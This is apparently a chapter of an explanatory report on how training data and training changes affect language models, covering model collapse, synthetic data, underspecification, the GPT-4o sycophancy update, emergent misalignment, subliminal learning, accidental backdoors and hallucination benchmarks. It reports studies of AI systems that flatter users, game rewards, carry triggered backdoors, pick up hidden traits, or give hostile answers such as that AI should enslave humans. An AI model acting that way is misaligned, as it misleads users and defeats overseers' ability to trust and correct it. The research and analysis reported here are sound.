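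Real training sets also receive new human writing, usually mixed with machine-written text that nobody has labelled. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for normal distributions. If every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates converge on the true values. The share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly enough.

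Convergence can be very slow, though. Each batch moves the estimated mean towards the true mean only in proportion to the share of its data that is real. If less than half of each batch is generated, the mean converges at the same rate as with real data alone, so halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. If 90% is generated, it takes about 32 times as much. A developer who can tell real text from generated text would therefore need much less data.

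### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how quickly extra data improves a model.

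The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In one experiment, the error of a face generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same plot as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error stayed bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) also finds that collapse persists in the limit of very large datasets and models, even when only a small fraction of the data is synthetic. That gives developers a reason to remove poor synthetic text, but it doesn't contradict a proof that the error stays finite.

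Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare cases, often to the detriment of minority groups. They don't know how many cases will be lost or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study on adding data, so the two papers aren't independent, but the argument about definitions holds up without that study.

### Machine-written text on the web

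*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited, up by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected, such as the Internet Archive.

Other counts differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. That figure is the share of pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for the pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag. Language does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English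 than in other languages.

Newer pages contain much more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues estimate that over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release contain it. Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) cites the company Graphite's estimate that about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers held back because such articles do poorly in search results.

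These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a training set, which also depends on filtering and on how much older text a developer includes. Filters might even raise that share, since some, like Olmo 3's, favour text that resembles chatbot conversations.

### Synthetic data that developers choose

Developers also generate training text on purpose. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe generating over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training data that combines natural text, altered web pages, and problems and solutions generated from scratch, with duplicates removed.

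The largest controlled comparison suggests that the effect of synthetic text depends heavily on its type. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than web text, and newly generated "textbooks" alone were notably worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages. The study also covers only one generation of synthetic data, so it does not test what happens when developers repeat the process.

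Rephrasing differs from the collapse experiments because each generated passage starts from a real one, so a rare subject can survive if the source text includes it. *It's All Training* (2026) uses this approach to build a dataset almost entirely from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model of about 600 million parameters trained only on this dataset scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs, even after those models had extra training to answer questions. It did worse than an open model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge, as expected given that the source articles leave out most of the web.

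A model can introduce errors when it rephrases a real source. If the generating model misstates a drug dose while rephrasing a page, the next model trained on that text will learn the mistake. If the generating model makes the same mistake consistently, the error acts like a biased label, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

### Evidence from deployed models

None of these studies identifies a deployed model that collapse has harmed. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models have continued to improve dramatically, which is strong evidence against a general decline so far. It is weaker evidence against a decline on rare cases, which barely affect average scores.

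A developer could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one only on text from before ChatGPT's release and the other on an equal amount of recent text, and testing both on rare subjects. The questions would have to be about things that haven't changed since 2022, or the model trained on older text would lose just because its information was out of date.

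## Training changes with effects nobody predicted

Developers can describe exactly how they train a model, including the data, the loss function, the rewards and the rule for adjusting the parameters. But they can't predict from that description how the finished model will behave on inputs they haven't tried, so they have to train it and test it. A learning algorithm can therefore be poorly understood even though each of its steps is simple. If the tests leave out an important kind of input, users may be the first to discover how the training affected the model's behavior on it.

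### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the rate b at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that people stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

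b − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. Both b = 0.3 with D = 10 and b = 1.2 with D = 1 give a rate of 0.2. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and only 1.5% in the second. The starting point of the training program's search determines which answer it returns.

Neural networks have far more parameters that the data can leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, varying only the random starting point of the fine-tuning. They then ran *stress tests* on all the copies, using altered photographs. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard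 deviation between copies in brackets.

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed in accuracy more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart. Greater difficulty alone would have lowered every copy's accuracy by about the same amount. Picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped much, because that score had no clear relationship with accuracy on altered images.

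The team found the same problem in medical software. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random start, differed more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test, although only 287 images came from that camera. These models are old, but the experiment on backdoors in agents showed that newer ones vary too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changing what training rewards can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that tests miss. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on May 2, adds that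 the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

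An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w > 1.0(1 − w) + 0.5w

which means when w is above about 0.57. Starting from w = 0.5, one change that adds 0.05 leaves the frank answer ahead. Two such changes put the flattering answer ahead, and training then favours flattery.

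The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions, and in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

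A bigger trial might not have helped, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward in training the update and as one of the measures in such trials. The trial therefore shared a bias with the training. Held-out tests of the health-care software that predicted spending instead of illness had the same weakness.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the model's system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also changed its release process, committing to block a launch over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality even when the numerical results look good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial for some releases, and announce even subtle updates.

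OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares versions with one change removed at a time. The user ratings probably contributed, but we can't tell how much.

### A habit that spread to later models

A later case from OpenAI was less serious and easier to trace. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

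OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning data, so the pattern could pass to later models. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Nobody was harmed, but a less conspicuous pattern could have spread the same way unnoticed.

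### Emergent misalignment

The goblins appeared in answers that training had rewarded, but in *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that were not in the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

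Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). According to the article, the 20% figure comes from selected questions, and the rate on a larger set was 5.9%. Results also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer such answers, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code.

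In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), one of the researchers, describes three controls that help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, so insecure code alone was not responsible. A third model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them.

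Evans suggests that a malicious assistant would be more likely than a helpful one to hide security flaws in its code, so training on each example makes the model slightly more malicious. A model that was malicious only about code would fit the examples just as well, but nothing in the data rewards the model for staying helpful on other subjects.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result to models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. The team, from OpenAI, also looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler components. They found a component that they named a "toxic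 persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the team changed the component directly.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a change of persona explains the misalignment. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also found no single internal direction shared by all the misaligned models.

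So emergent misalignment is at least partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. But a developer can't use a ranking of questions to tell whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all, because any dataset, good or bad, is closer to some questions than to others.

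Measured misalignment rates also depend on how answers are graded. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the same answers under different settings and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on a dataset about excrement. Rates like these might reflect a general weakening of earlier training rather than anything specific to malicious examples.

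The effect holds up under a stricter test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so the rate alone doesn't show how a model misbehaves. The team considers the cause still contested.

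### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. The problem is harder to spot than in emergent misalignment, where a careful reader could see that the training examples were bad.

Cloud and colleagues instruct one model, the teacher, to favour something, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but properly formatted numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that this filter removed 23–38% of the number data in the original experiments. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining data. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. The researchers also found this kind of transfer when the student was trained on computer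 code or written reasoning from the teacher. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared origin matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its parameters can't move in the opposite direction from the teacher's step, whatever inputs it trains on, and they nearly always move at least partly in the same direction.

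The argument is short if we measure imitation by squared error. Let d be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that says how the outputs respond to such changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size h that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by

s = h JᵀJd

The overlap between the two changes is

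d · s = h |Jd|²

which can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a square. If the student had started with different parameters, its matrix would be different and the square would no longer appear.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will express the trait. The overlap could be tiny, and real fine-tuning takes many steps. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

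The transfer also depended on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues used the same standard prompt in training and testing, the student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they left out the prompt in testing, the same student chose wolves 12.9% of the time. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. These results give good reason not to expect hidden traits to pass routinely between models. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original GPT-4o results also depended on LoRA.

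Other work provides evidence that the mechanism is real. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated the data prevented the transfer. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly over further generations of models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait can miss the change. The transfer may not require numbers or other text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs and acquired a trait through the scores that another model gave those outputs.

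### Are these only laboratory effects?

Both effects come from experiments that differ from ordinary product development. In the first emergent-misalignment experiment, every training example was bad, whereas most examples in real datasets are good. Wang and colleagues found little broad misalignment after fine-tuning on natural human-written data, except when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. They also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 good examples.

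Good data may not fully reverse misalignment, even when the behaviour almost disappears from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the team asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding examples, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. After further training on 10,000 good examples, misalignment still appeared when prompts contained cues from code, so some users can still encounter it.

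Anthropic reported in 2025 that models also became misaligned in more realistic training, after they learned *reward hacking* (earning a reward by cheating) in coding environments from its production training. The researchers had first told the models about possible cheats, either in prompts or in invented documents. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In four runs where models learned to cheat from documents, average misalignment scores were 5.7–12.8%, with scores of up to 65% on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In a different set-up, the largest model became less misaligned. The effect can therefore occur outside Anthropic's systems, but developers can't reliably predict whether it will.

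None of these studies shows that emergent misalignment or subliminal learning has harmed users of a commercial product. The sycophantic update and the goblins are better evidence that real training has unpredicted effects, though they don't prove that the stranger laboratory effects are common.

### Poisoned or merely unfortunate data

Sabotage and accident can produce the same fault, as with the spam filter that caught a supplier's emails. The model would have turned out the same whether the 6,000 insecure programs came from a saboteur or from careless programmers.

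A backdoor can even form by accident. Evans reports that researchers can create one deliberately by including insecure code only in examples that contain a trigger. But Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result simply by mixing bad data with good. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Bad recipes included by accident could have made fish a trigger in the same way.

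Subliminal learning makes inspection even harder, because the data may contain no bad example to find. A list of numbers generated by one model can pass an unwanted trait to another model built from the same base model, yet be harmless to a model built from a different one. To check for this, a developer needs to know which model generated the data and what instructions it had, as well as what the data contain.

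## Why language models give false answers about rare facts

A language model can produce false statements even if every document in its training data is true. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. They tried three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these *hallucinations*.

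*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations are ordinary statistical errors. Pretrained models make these errors because text contains many facts that no pattern predicts, and post-training fails to remove them partly because most tests reward guessing. A theorem supports the claim about pretraining, but the claim about post-training is an argument about incentives and has less evidence behind it.

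### Judging statements and generating them

The theorem compares generating a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the second task, since it assigns a probability to every statement and we can count those above some cut-off as accepted. A model that judges badly in this way must also generate errors. The symbols are:

- V and E, the sets of valid statements and errors, with |V| and |E| for the number in each (gibberish is in neither)
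- p, the distribution of the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors
- p̂, the model's own distribution
- err, the probability that a statement generated by the model is in E
- errᵢᵢᵥ, the share of statements the model misjudges in an "Is-It-Valid" test, where half come from p and half come at random from E, and the model accepts a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|
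- δ, the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to the accepted statements and the total that p gives them

The bound is then

err ≥ 2 errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof has two parts, because the model can misjudge a statement by accepting an error or by rejecting a truth. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that the model accepts is no larger than its probability of generating one of them. If the rejected truths make up a share r of the training text, the model must also give rejected statements a total probability of r, apart from the discrepancy δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because truths and errors each make up half of the test.

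A model with no information about a person's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all and gets half of the test wrong. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

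When people ask a model many different questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For yes-or-no questions, this ratio is at least 1, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

### Facts that appear only once

Unlike birthdays, spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell correctly from examples. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning facts like birthdays to training an image classifier on photographs of pets labelled with their birthdays. No algorithm could predict a new pet's birthday from its photograph.

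To work out how often a model will run into such gaps, we need the probability that the next fact of some kind is missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data alone. Draw N statements independently from the same source and set one aside at random. The chance that it matches none of the other N − 1 is the chance that a fresh statement would be new to a collection of that size. But a statement matches none of the others exactly when it appears once. If fact i has probability qᵢ, both quantities average

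Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

So the share of statements that appear exactly once, the *singleton rate*, estimates how much is missing.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A model that imitates the source will also state the birthdays of such people about 20% of the time, but it can only guess the dates and will nearly always be wrong. The rate is a share of statements rather than of people, so thousands of repetitions of Einstein's birthday lower it.

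Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first proved a bound of this kind. The 2025 version adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With δ at zero and 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. With a million examples, the guarantee is only 8%, although 20% is still the natural expectation. Kalai and colleagues also show that some training method can achieve about 20% while keeping δ at zero, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

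This is a form of estimation error, but collecting more text may not reduce it. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because new text keeps introducing new obscure people and events.

The singleton rate doesn't explain some of the best-known hallucinations. A court fined a group of lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited cases a chatbot had made up. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in many places, on their authors' web pages and in several indexes, so invented references aren't statistically inevitable. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Kalai and colleagues put such failures under "poor models". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step,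 spelled the word out and found one. The miscount is closer to approximation error, and a better model can fix it.

Kalai and colleagues also treat errors copied from bad data as a separate category, "garbage in, garbage out", and cite the experiment on poisoned medical data as an example. They don't analyze it formally because they consider it self-evident that bad data affects pretraining much as it affects classifiers. Their theorem assumes error-free text, so they expect higher error rates with real data. Copied errors and errors about rare facts need different remedies. Correcting a false web page can prevent a copied error, but it doesn't help with a fact that no page states. Training a model to abstain when its confidence is low won't stop it from repeating a falsehood that appeared a hundred times in its training data.

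### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Both bounds subtract δ, so a model with a large δ can avoid errors. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements. If the training text always gives a date, this model's δ is 1 and neither bound requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a less trivial program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise abstains.

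Calibration usually means agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The δ in the theorem is a narrower measure that compares probabilities of text at a single cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to statements above the cut-off, raising those probabilities by the same factor would lower its loss, so training would normally make that change. The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models that imitate text well, but it need not apply to a post-trained model that says "I don't know" more often than people do in the training text.

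OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 support this account, but only indirectly. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. The support is indirect because choosing between four given answers is a different task from generating a statement.

Despite the title of their 2024 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI now lists that belief as a misconception. A model can avoid false statements by abstaining, but abstaining doesn't supply the missing fact. A model that abstained only when it had no information would lose only a few lucky guesses, but those cases are hard to identify. OpenAI observes that this can be easier for a weaker model. A model with no knowledge of Māori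 can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

Looking facts up, as AI search summaries do, reduces hallucinations when the search finds a reliable page. When it doesn't, the model must again either guess or abstain.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

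They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns also changed the miscalibration without changing the singleton rate. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. With a singleton rate of about 28%, this cut hallucination in the smallest T5 model by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any of the models.

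These experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination well, but making models less calibrated is not yet a usable treatment. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so a less calibrated model can make fewer errors but won't necessarily do so. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied so much between models that they use the bound as a guide rather than a formula. Their models were also small, their language-model data were artificial, and Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, reviewed the paper. We can't learn the singleton rate in a commercial model's training data from these experiments, so we can't use them to determine how much of a chatbot's error that rate explains.

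The results raise a question about removing duplicates, which is how the Olmo 3 pipeline discarded about two thirds of its filtered pages. If all the mentions of a fact are copies of one page, deduplication turns the fact into a singleton. Developers have good reasons to remove copies, such as preventing overfitting, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up repeated facts too often. Keeping some duplicates might still be worthwhile for text with many rare facts.

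### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

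A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability c of being right, a guess is worth c − k(1 − c) on average. This is positive only when c is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

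OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from its figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 for a wrong answer puts it behind the more cautious model. With a penalty of 3, it is far behind, but a model that never answered would score zero and beat both. Even the more cautious model was therefore guessing too often for a user who needs 75% confidence.

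Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions state how confident a model must be to answer. A model can then adjust to each threshold, and a developer can check whether it does. The researchers want this change in the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing.

The incentive to guess is real, but it is harder to show how much hallucination it causes. Evaluations influence which models developers release and what they reward in training, but OpenAI acknowledges that they don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI's two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, and the paper doesn't compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules.

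### The Omniscience test

The AA-Omniscience test, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models can't search the web and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, scaled to run from −100 to 100. A model that always abstained would score zero, and in November 2025 only three of 36 models scored higher than that.

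The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The table converts it into a share of all questions. The first three rows use the 2025 questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
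|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort, version 1.1) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about twice Haiku's, but Fable 5.2 gave roughly half as many wrong answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it abstained on, it still gets 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

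The Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy. The model has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap between them shows that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. It is tiny by current standards, so its result supports OpenAI's point that a model can recognise its limits without knowing much.

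The better choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm an error would do, so a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer Carbon even if a student looking for ideas might prefer Fable. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4%, so it must have answered fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Its net score is below Fable's, so it can't have got more than about two thirds right. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and Carbon would beat it if it answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

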